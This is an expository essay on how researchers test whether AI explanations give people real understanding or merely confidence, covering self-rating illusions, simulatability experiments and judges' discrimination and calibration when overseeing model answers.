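# Measuring whether an explanation transfers understanding rather than confidence

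## What does it mean for an explanation to transfer understanding?

An explanation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system transfers understanding when it lets a person do something they could not do before, such as predict the system's next answer or catch one of its mistakes. An explanation can also make a person more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. Researchers in computer science, psychology and education have built several kinds of test to distinguish these outcomes. When they choose what to score, they take a position in an older philosophical debate about what understanding is, usually without saying so.

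The need for such tests has grown with language models. The field of explainable AI began with narrow systems, such as classifiers that predict whether a borrower will repay, which were often reliable but gave no reasons. Researchers devised methods to supply the reasons, typically a chart of the input features that most influenced a prediction, and hoped these would make users trust the system more. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, will produce a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that this changes the problem from increasing trust to helping users trust correct answers and distrust incorrect ones.

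### What an explanation can change in a person

For their experiment, they recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and they chose the problems so that four of the eight answers were wrong. The participants had enough school science to follow an argument but, by design, too little to solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answers. Another group also saw an explanation, written by a second model, that argued for the answer. Everyone judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

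Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers without explanations and 66.0% with them, although half the answers were wrong in both cases. The share of correct judgements also rose, from 53.8% to 58.3%, so the paper's summary that such explanations persuade without informing is a little too strong. With about 25 people in each group, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in acceptance is only somewhat stronger.

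An explanation can change a reader's belief about the answer, her confidence in that belief, her trust in the model, or her ability to solve a similar problem or see why a tempting alternative fails. Only the ability counts as understanding in the sense that the tests try to measure, because the other changes can all happen to someone who would do no better on the next problem. For example, a participant who reads a tidy explanation of a wrong answer to a chemistry problem may believe the answer, feel sure of it, and become readier to accept the model's next answer, without being any better at solving similar problems.

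Experiments that measure one of these changes often don't measure the others. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of the factors behind a model's predictions, with and without accompanying text from a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales, but no task tested whether they could do more than before. Explanations also don't always raise confidence. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence in their own decisions was nearly the same across three groups. On a seven-point scale, it was 5.70 for those who read explanations of an AI system's verdict, 5.78 for those who read explanations of its uncertainty and 5.78 for those who read none.

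Better joint decisions by a person and an AI do not show that an explanation transferred understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which incorrect explanations made people perform worse, but objects that these experiments measured the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. The explanations may have changed how often people followed the AI's advice without changing how well they understood the system.

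### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers have a standard case showing that someone can be told why something happened without understanding why. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* quotes it from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a parent tells this to a young child who has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, at least on Pritchard's reading, but does not understand why. The child would have no basis for saying whether the fire would have started with the power switched off.

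In *Understanding Why* (2015), Alison Hills gives an account of what the child lacks. She argues that to understand why something is so, a person must have the reason under their "cognitive control", which is a set of abilities. Hannon's survey lists several: following someone else's explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the conclusion from the reason. In Hills's own example, which is moral, someone whose parents taught them that giving to charity is right, because we owe help to the very needy, may still be unable to judge a case where the sacrifice is larger or the need less pressing. The philosopher Stephen Grimm emphasises the ability to say what would happen if things were different.

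A feeling of insight does not belong in the definition of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits Henk de Regt with the argument that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and notes that conspiracy theories often produce it. Stated as experimental tasks, the ability account is that a person understands something to the degree that they can predict what it will do, answer what-if questions about it, find errors in claims about it and solve new cases.

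Some philosophers hold that these abilities are only signs of understanding, which is itself a mental state, roughly an accurate inner model of how a thing works. Someone who has that state might then fail a test because of nerves or trouble finding words, and someone who lacks it might pass from memory. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, reply that nobody can inspect the state directly, and that even defenders of this view decide which state counts as understanding by looking at what it lets people do. They argue that if an extremely competent person turned out to have an unexpected inner model, we would still credit that person with understanding and widen our idea of which states qualify. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, accepts that the abilities constitute understanding but holds that they are of the same kind as the abilities involved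 in ordinary factual knowledge.

This dispute matters less to an experimenter than one might expect, since both camps would have to look at performance. But the objection matters in practice because any test includes only a handful of tasks, and a person can pass a narrow set with a shortcut that happens to work on those items. A high score is evidence of understanding only over the range of cases that the items cover.

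Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. A traveller who is told that the train arrives at 4:15 then knows when it arrives. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not normally pass from speaker to hearer this way, and Hills's account suggests that this is because abilities are hard to convey in words. Others point to easy cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. For example, a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", and the listener understands at once. But the listener already knew that traffic delays journeys. The same explanation may therefore give one person an ability and another only a sentence to repeat, depending on what each already knew. Experimenters use "transfer" to mean a measurable improvement on new items that comes from what a person learned on earlier ones.

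### The model and its subject

Researchers also need to state what the person is supposed to understand, because an explanation of an AI system's answer can help someone understand the subject of the answer, such as chemistry, or the behaviour of the model that gave it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, write the correct answer to an input *x* as *f*(*x*), the model's answer as *g*(*x*), and the model's error as *z*(*x*), which is 1 where *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ and 0 where they agree. They measure a person's understanding of each function by how close the person's own estimate is to it. They sorted 32 earlier experiments by these three kinds of understanding and found no quantitative behavioural measure that fell outside them.

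A chemist who has never used a particular model may understand *f* well and *g* hardly at all. A tester who knows no chemistry may notice that the model uses a textbook formula whether or not it applies, and so be able to predict the model's answers without knowing which are right.

Confusing the two objects can ruin a test. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions and the experimenters ask people to predict its answers. The chemist can ignore the model, answer the questions directly and score 90%. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against this by balancing their items between those the model got right and those it got wrong. On questions with two possible answers, the chemist's method then does no better than chance.

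Finding the model's errors (*z*) requires understanding both the task (*f*) and the model (*g*). On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about a person's prior intuitions about the task, explanations can improve the person's grasp of *g* but not of *f* or *z*. An explanation from the model carries information about how it reached its answer, but to judge whether that answer is right, a person has to compare it with what they already know or believe about the subject. A language model's written derivation gives the reader more to work with than a chart of input features because it can be checked line by line, but the reader must be competent to check it.

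### What an overseer stands to lose

A judge is the person or model that must decide whether an AI system's answer is right. A judge is also an overseer if its verdicts are used to supervise the system. Overseers increasingly supervise systems that know more about the subject than they do, so they rely on the explainer, the system or method that produces the explanation. If the explanation raises only their confidence, they feel better informed but approve more wrong answers along with more right ones, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard.

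Two properties of a judge matter here. Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones (there are several formulas for it). Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the rate at which the judge is right. A judge can have either property without the other. If half the answers in a set are wrong, a judge who says "50% likely to be right" to every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help sort them. A judge who says 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one separates them perfectly but is far too confident about the wrong ones.

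In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the one-sided explanation separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the group without explanations, but they also accepted more wrong answers. Half the answers were wrong, so we can calculate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers from the published figures. With the explanation, acceptance rose from about 61% to 75% for right answers and from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones. If a larger experiment confirmed these numbers, the explanation could leave an overseer worse off when a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

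The examination problems in that study are checkable questions, because the experimenters could establish the correct answers independently of both the model and the participants. The participants could not verify the chemistry themselves, which put them in something like an overseer's position, but their ignorance did not make the questions uncheckable. A question is uncheckable when no one can establish the correct answer at the time the judgement is needed. For example, an AI company that has to decide this month on a new training method might ask its model whether the method will leave the next model honest in situations nobody has yet thought to test.

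Predictions of the model's behaviour are easier to score, because experimenters can check them by running the model, even on a question whose true answer nobody knows. On such a question, they cannot score the judge's verdict on whether the model's answer is right, which is the verdict an overseer has to give.

### Controls that make a score mean something

A score measured only after an explanation is hard to interpret, because people who correctly predict 70% of a model's outputs might have done as well without the explanation. A sound test therefore also measures the same ability in people who saw the same material with no explanation. Hase and Bansal gave users 16 examples of a model's inputs and outputs and had them predict its output on new inputs. The users then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. This isolates the explanation's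 effect better than a single score would, but some of any improvement could come from studying the examples twice.

Testing on held-out items, questions that nobody showed, explained or answered during the learning phase, also guards against explanations that contain the answer. LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each input feature pushed a prediction up or down, displays the model's predicted output alongside its estimates, so a person tested on an explained example can copy the prediction. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and for testing. In fact-checking, Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, requires new claims because a correct verdict on an old claim may show only that the person remembers the correction. A test of discrimination has to relax this rule, because the judge reads an explanation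 of the same answer they are judging. Its score measures how much the explanation helps with that answer, but doesn't show whether the judge has learned anything for the next question.

If participants choose whether to read explanations, those who do may be more curious or better prepared, and would have scored higher anyway. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see an explanation or only the answer, so their groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Hase and Bansal randomised which explanation method each user received, but no group went through the second round without explanations, so they cannot fully separate the effect of explanation from that of practice. Trattner's proposed protocol adds a choice of comparison groups, one that practises checking claims without AI and another that spends the same time on something unrelated. Someone who learns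 more from an AI system than from an unrelated activity may still learn less than they would have from practising alone.

The four kinds of test below apply these controls to different abilities.

| Kind of test | What the person does | Ability scored | Object of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Studies explained examples of a model's behaviour, then predicts its output on a new input | Prediction | The model |
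| Counterfactual simulation | Reads an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output on an altered version of the input | Answering what-if questions | The model |
| Discrimination | Reads a model's answer with an explanation, then accepts or rejects the answer | Finding errors | The model's errors, which depend on both the model and the subject |
| Unassisted test | Works on new problems after the experimenters have removed the explainer | Solving new cases | The subject |

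## Why not simply ask people whether they understood?

Each of the four tests needs new items, a comparison group and a way of scoring the answers. Asking people how well they understood an explanation needs only a rating scale, and researchers in explainable AI often settle for that. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, object that a single rating gives people little reason to examine what they know before answering. By then, psychologists had spent two decades documenting how inaccurate such ratings can be.

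### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran the classic experiments in 2002. They first taught participants a seven-point scale of understanding. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the instructions illustrated the bottom, middle and top of the scale with sample explanations of a crossbow. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next they wrote out how four of the items worked, step by step, and rated their understanding again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* adds that participants also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation before a last rating.

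People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Someone who has used zippers all her life might rate her understanding a 5, then start writing and find that she cannot say what the slider does to the teeth. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little or none of it for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films, so general overconfidence does not explain it. People notice at once when they don't know a capital, but it is much less clear what a complete explanation of a mechanism would contain, which makes it harder to notice that anything is missing.

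Regression to the mean, which Wilson discusses, might account for some of the fall, but on its own it should not lower the average of a whole group. People who happen to give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, whatever they do in between, and unusually low ratings tend to rise in the same way. Regression should also affect ratings of film plots as much as ratings of zippers.

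### Why an explanation feels like knowledge

"How does this work?" can mean "How do I use this?" or "What mechanism makes it work?" Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who rate their understanding of a device may be answering the easier question of whether they can use it, rather than the harder one of whether they know its mechanism. Similarly, a user who has learned which facts a loan-scoring model uses may feel that she knows how it combines them.

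People also count knowledge they could look up as partly their own. Wilson describes an experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, who told participants about invented phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to get, even though there was nothing for them to learn. Chatbots make an answer to almost any question easy to get, and according to the essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the illusion is likely to grow as access gets easier.

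Readers also seem to mistake ease of reading for a grasp of the subject. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fluent explanations made readers feel they understood more without improving their comprehension.

Ease alone doesn't explain why people find an explanation satisfying, though, because technical jargon makes a text harder to follow and can still make it more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One example explained why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The plain version was circular: because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves, but it explained no more. Participants rated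 circular explanations 0.68 points more satisfying when jargon was added. When jargon replaced the plain words, satisfaction still rose by 0.40 points, although the explanations became less comprehensible.

Participants could tell that the plain circular version had a gap, but they assumed that jargon filled it, even when Cruz and Lombrozo used made-up words such as "dryholysis". With complete explanations, which set out each step from cause to effect, added jargon had no detectable effect on satisfaction and substituted jargon lowered it. So readers gave the explainer the benefit of the doubt where the explanation was empty, rather than simply being impressed by long words. This is a problem when a judge has to assess answers outside her own field.

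The philosopher J. D. Trout drew on findings of this kind in 2002 to argue that the sense of understanding that accompanies a scientific explanation often comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it. When it does, the feeling is poor evidence that the explanation is true. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue that scientists may have the same illusion in their own work.

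In *The Seductions of Clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that because nobody can investigate everything, people treat a sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a matter enough. Anyone who can produce that sense without the understanding can therefore get people to stop asking questions. Both arguments hold even if the feeling is usually right, because they require only that something other than understanding can produce it and that the person who has it cannot tell which did.

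### Ratings after explanations from AI systems

*Overconfidence without Understanding* adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a chatbot. The researchers had 102 university students predict how well they could explain the answers to four questions, write the explanations, and then rate them. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group read the same texts without the chatbot, and a third read nothing.

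The chatbot group showed the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating. Its members also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had read the same words directly. Since the content was identical, the difference seems to come from how it was delivered, perhaps because a conversation feels like working something out. The three groups were small, drawn from a pool of 102, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

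Chromik and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation. They asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The interface listed 16 loan requests in a table and shaded each cell red or blue to show how much that fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk. The shading came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features. Forty people did the study with a moderator present, and 107 did it alone online.

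The online group spent five minutes with the predictions alone and rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7. After exploring the shaded table, they rated it 4.75. They then explained in writing how the model worked and took an eight-question test, which mostly required predicting the model's output for a new borrower. They averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings stayed at about 4.6 through the writing and the test, and fell to 3.64 only when they saw their results.

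That final rating was lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanation. This doesn't show that the explanations taught them nothing, because no group took the test without first seeing the explanations. The study does show that people could get about two thirds of the questions wrong without noticing as they answered.

Asking people to rate an answer has the same weakness as asking them to rate themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a language model's explanation of its answer to a quiz question and state the probability that the answer was right. In the part of the study that varied the explanations, 179 people judged 40 questions each. Some explanations were about 100 words long, some were about 30, and some were only a line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

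The extra hundred words of reasoning in the longer explanations raised people's confidence but had no other effect that the experiment could detect. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). Here, that is the probability that a person gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the statistical analysis favoured the view that length made no difference.

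The models' internal probabilities for their own answers separated right from wrong with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the explanation's wording ("not sure", "sure") matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can evidently use an accurate expression of doubt, but most explanations did not contain one.

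Those models are now old, and newer ones can show users their reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems from the American law school admission test, with an AI system to help. One group saw only the system's answers, a second also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI system got five of the ten right, and afterwards asked participants how many they thought they had solved.

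| Average result | Answer only | Summary of reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate (of 10) | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups can be compared most directly because both used GPT-5. The summaries raised trust but did not change performance. The third group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, which exposes its full reasoning, and had to press a button to see each answer. Any of these differences could explain the third group's lower score.

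Participants in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, and their estimates barely correlated with the scores (about 0.1 in each group). Luck could explain the weak correlation. If every participant had a 60% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would spread the scores by about 1.5 points, roughly the spread observed. Even someone with an accurate sense of her general ability could not have predicted that variation. But luck does not explain the overestimate, since it averages out over nearly 200 people.

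*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Using ChatGPT, 246 people solved about 13 of 20 such problems, about three more than an earlier group had solved without AI, but they believed they had solved about 17. In a follow-up with 452 people, offering a bonus for accurate estimates did not remove the error. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

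Asking people to rate the explanation instead of themselves has the same problem. Hase and Bansal found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how well the users could anticipate the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible a language model's explanation seemed and how precisely it let people predict the model's other answers.

### What ratings are good for

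Self-reports are still useful because people act on what they think they know. Wilson notes that those who overrate their understanding may turn down expert advice. An overseer who feels sure of an answer is likely to stop checking it, so a researcher who wants to know when overseers stop checking has to measure how sure they feel, which a test of ability would not reveal.

People's ratings of their own understanding can also be accurate. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) describes three experiments in which people read either an introduction to natural selection or an unrelated text. Those who read the introduction became more confident that they understood natural selection, and this increase matched the knowledge they had gained.

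Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests a simple fix, which is to have people write out an explanation before they rate themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo tried this with their circular explanations. After participants attempted their own explanations, their satisfaction with the jargon-filled versions fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13. Both versions were equally empty, so the exercise removed part of jargon's unwarranted advantage. Participants also became better at predicting how others would judge their explanations.

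How well writing corrects people's ratings depends on the effort they put in. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, writing lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95 in the moderated group, which spent about 11 minutes on it. The online participants spent under seven minutes, and their ratings hardly changed. Most users of an AI system resemble the online participants. The moderated group's average also rose again to 4.10 during the prediction test, before the participants learned how they had done.

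Writing also probably doesn't always work by showing people the particular gap in their knowledge. Wilson had participants explain six devices and then rate their understanding of those six and six others. Ratings of the unexplained devices fell even further. In an experiment by Meyers and colleagues that Wilson discusses, people who merely copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, though by less than people who composed one. Part of the effect, then, is a general loss of confidence. That may bring the average rating closer to the truth, but an evaluator usually wants to know which people understood, or which of two explanations taught more, and lowering everyone's rating by a point doesn't help with either.

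In Chromik and colleagues' study, test feedback had the most consistent effect on people's ratings of their own understanding, lowering them in both groups. But to give that feedback, a researcher must already have built and scored the test that the ratings were supposed to replace.

People can also learn more than they realize. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material in introductory physics at Harvard. Some students listened to a polished lecture while others worked through problems in small groups with the instructor's help, and then they swapped methods for a second topic. Students scored higher on a test after the active class but said they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers' explanation was that the active class took more effort and students read the effort as a sign of poor learning, which is the reverse of the fluency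 effect. A 2026 trial with an AI system found a milder mismatch in the same direction. Participants' test scores rose, but their assessment of their own knowledge did not.

In the physics course, the students' ratings put the two methods in the wrong order, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not have corrected them. That adjustment could work if people always overrated themselves by about the same amount.

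## Can people predict what the model will do next?

An experimenter can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs and counting how often they are right, rather than by asking them whether they understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks of this kind in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and says what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to output something else. For example, they might read why a model rejected a loan application and say what change would get it approved.

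Simulation tasks are a compromise between realism and cost. They use real people, who can be laypeople. Watching doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation would be more convincing, but experts' time is expensive. Scoring explanations with a formula is cheaper because it involves no people, but someone first has to show that the scores track what people get out of an explanation.

Neither task worked well as first written. Explaining the same input that a person is tested on often reveals the model's output, and collecting open-ended suggestions for changing an input is laborious. Hase and Bansal therefore tested forward simulation on new inputs. For the counterfactual task, they edited the inputs themselves and asked people only to predict the model's output.

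### How Hase and Bansal ran the tests

The researchers used two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data, with the same fields for every person, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one kind of data and one explanation method, and ten came back for a second session with a different combination. After the researchers excluded three people for low screening scores or working implausibly fast, they had 39 completed tests and 2,166 scored predictions.

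In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, each showing the correct label and the model's prediction. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without being able to look back at the examples. They repeated the predictions after seeing the same examples with explanations. The simulatability gain is the change in accuracy between the two rounds. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output on the edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction beside each item. A program made the edits, for instance by swapping a few words in a review for similar ones. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

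Hase and Bansal used four controls. Among other things, they tested people on different inputs from the ones explained, so that no one could copy answers, and they measured accuracy before giving any explanations. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly on the reviews and 71% on the income records, where guessing would give 50%. Without that baseline, a researcher could have credited the explanations with all the accuracy above chance.

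Third, Hase and Bansal balanced the items by whether the model was right, so that nobody could do well just by knowing the correct labels. The review model labelled 81% of sentences correctly, so someone who always gave the correct label would match it on about 13 items in a typical set of 16. They used equal numbers of correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives, so the same person would match the model on only 8. However, this makes errors half of the test, when the model makes them on only about a fifth of ordinary inputs, so the score does not estimate how well someone would predict the model in normal use.

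Finally, participants had to answer every item. Suppose an explanation reliably teaches that the model labels reviews containing the word "bittersweet" as positive. Participants who were allowed to skip questions could answer only the few reviews with that word and get nearly all of them right. Requiring an answer to every item shows how little of the model's behaviour the rule covers.

Researchers still use the two-round design, for example in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). But studies with people are hard to scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a shift towards using language models as simulators.

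### What the explanations added

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME feeds the model many slightly altered copies of an input, fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, and shows the features with the largest weights. A prototype model classifies an input by finding the most similar example in a small stored set, and shows that example as the reason. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input, the last of which flips the prediction. The fifth, a composite explanation, combines the other four.

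The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The first two result columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
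| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on the income records (+11.25 points, p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (+9.53 points, p = .032). Even these are shaky, because with 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be expected to look significant by chance if no explanation had any effect.

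The other 18 results don't show that the explanations failed, because the experiment could have missed a gain large enough to matter. With about four tests for each combination of method and data, the margins are wide. The composite explanation's effect on the reviews, for instance, could plausibly be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

All five changes in the counterfactual test are positive, averaging about 6 points, while those in the forward test average close to zero. Participants could see the explanation as they answered the counterfactual test, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was difficult. This pattern suggests that an explanation may help someone reason about the case in front of them without teaching them much they can apply to the next one.

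Two of the counterfactual items show what a useful explanation has to contain. In one, the model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had identified as the words that pushed the model towards a positive label. A reader of that explanation could infer that the label would stay the same. Among participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations for this item, correct answers rose from three of six to five of six.

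The second sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also labelled positive. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and "human" to "devoid", among other things, and the label flipped. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" made a positive label very likely, which gave participants no basis for predicting the label of a sentence without that word. The rule gave a sufficient condition for the prediction, but participants needed to know which conditions were necessary. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after explanations.

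Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income records, prototypes got the lowest average rating of the five methods (4.20), although they had the clearest effect in the counterfactual test. The composite explanation got the second highest (5.10) and raised accuracy on those records by a third of a point. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Hase and Bansal note that this does not prove ratings are useless. The ranges allow for a weak relationship, but one too weak for ratings to replace the test.

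### Why explanations help in some cases

These results may be modest because participants only read about the model and never got to try it out. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 participants experiment with models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do little better than chance and so have few good intuitions. Participants first guessed the model's verdict on a review. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in its verdict, and could see the updated confidence after each change. Some groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's verdict. Every third review was a test item without highlights, so participants didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. By the end, a typical participant had seen the model's response to about 225 versions of the reviews.

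None of the explanations made people detectably better at guessing the verdicts. This was true even of a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and which many researchers consider interpretable by design. Participants who saw its weights guessed 54.5% of verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. These figures include guesses from the start of the session, before participants had learned much, so they may understate what people knew by the end.

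The editing task gave a different result. The second model was BERT, a neural language model. Participants who had trained with highlights and a list of telltale words, both taken from a simpler model that imitated BERT, reversed BERT's verdict on the test reviews 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for people who had trained without explanations. But they were no better at predicting the verdict. A person can lower the model's confidence by changing one or two influential words, but to predict its verdict on a whole review, they have to estimate the combined effect of dozens of words, some pushing towards "fake" and others towards "genuine".

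A linear model is much easier to predict from its formula when the formula has fewer features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked people to predict the price a linear model would give for a New York apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its past predictions. Those who saw a formula with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, came closest to the model's price, while those who saw one with eight features did worse than those who saw no formula. The formula stayed on the screen during the test, so the experiment measured how well people can use an explanation rather than what they retain from it.

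Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found larger gains that carried over to new items. They tested 1,150 people and put different people in each condition, which removed the practice effect that Hase and Bansal could not rule out. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's classification of each, then predicted its classification of seven new ones. During the tests they could look back at the training images but saw no explanations of the new ones. In most groups, the training images came with a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the model. One group saw no heatmap, and another saw a heatmap unrelated to the model, in case any heatmap would make people pay closer attention.

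Whether heatmaps helped depended on the images. In the first set, a model meant to distinguish huskies from wolves had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants without heatmaps correctly predicted about 62% of its answers, averaged over the three tests, and those who had trained with the best heatmap method predicted about 82%. In the second set, where the model sorted leaves from two plant families, the best method raised accuracy from about 75% to 85%. In the third, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped. Accuracy was about 60% without heatmaps and between 54% and 60% with them. The irrelevant heatmap produced no real gain on any of the three sets, so closer attention does not explain the gains on the first two.

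The leaf result is harder to interpret. The researchers did not balance those images by model correctness, because they assumed laypeople would know no botany. But participants could have learned some botany from the heatmaps, and if the model was usually right, learning to tell the leaves apart would also have improved their predictions of the model.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where the model looked but not what it found there. If a heatmap highlights the snow around a husky, the viewer can guess the rule at once. If the model is telling two kinds of fox apart and the heatmap highlights the ears, she still doesn't know whether it responds to their shape, size or colour. The researchers found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes, though this evidence is weak because they used only three sets of images. They also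 found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps helped people.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested 200 participants on a task in which accurate explanations were necessary for good predictions but not sufficient. A simulated AI had sorted jagged curves into two classes, and a heatmap marked the stretch of each curve that determined its class. The heatmap showed where to look, but participants had to discover for themselves that a peak there meant one class and a dip the other. With perfectly accurate heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of 20 test items correctly, while many of the rest stayed near chance. When the heatmap was displaced so that only 70% of it covered the right stretch, average prediction accuracy fell from 69% to 54%, and nobody got more than 15 items right.

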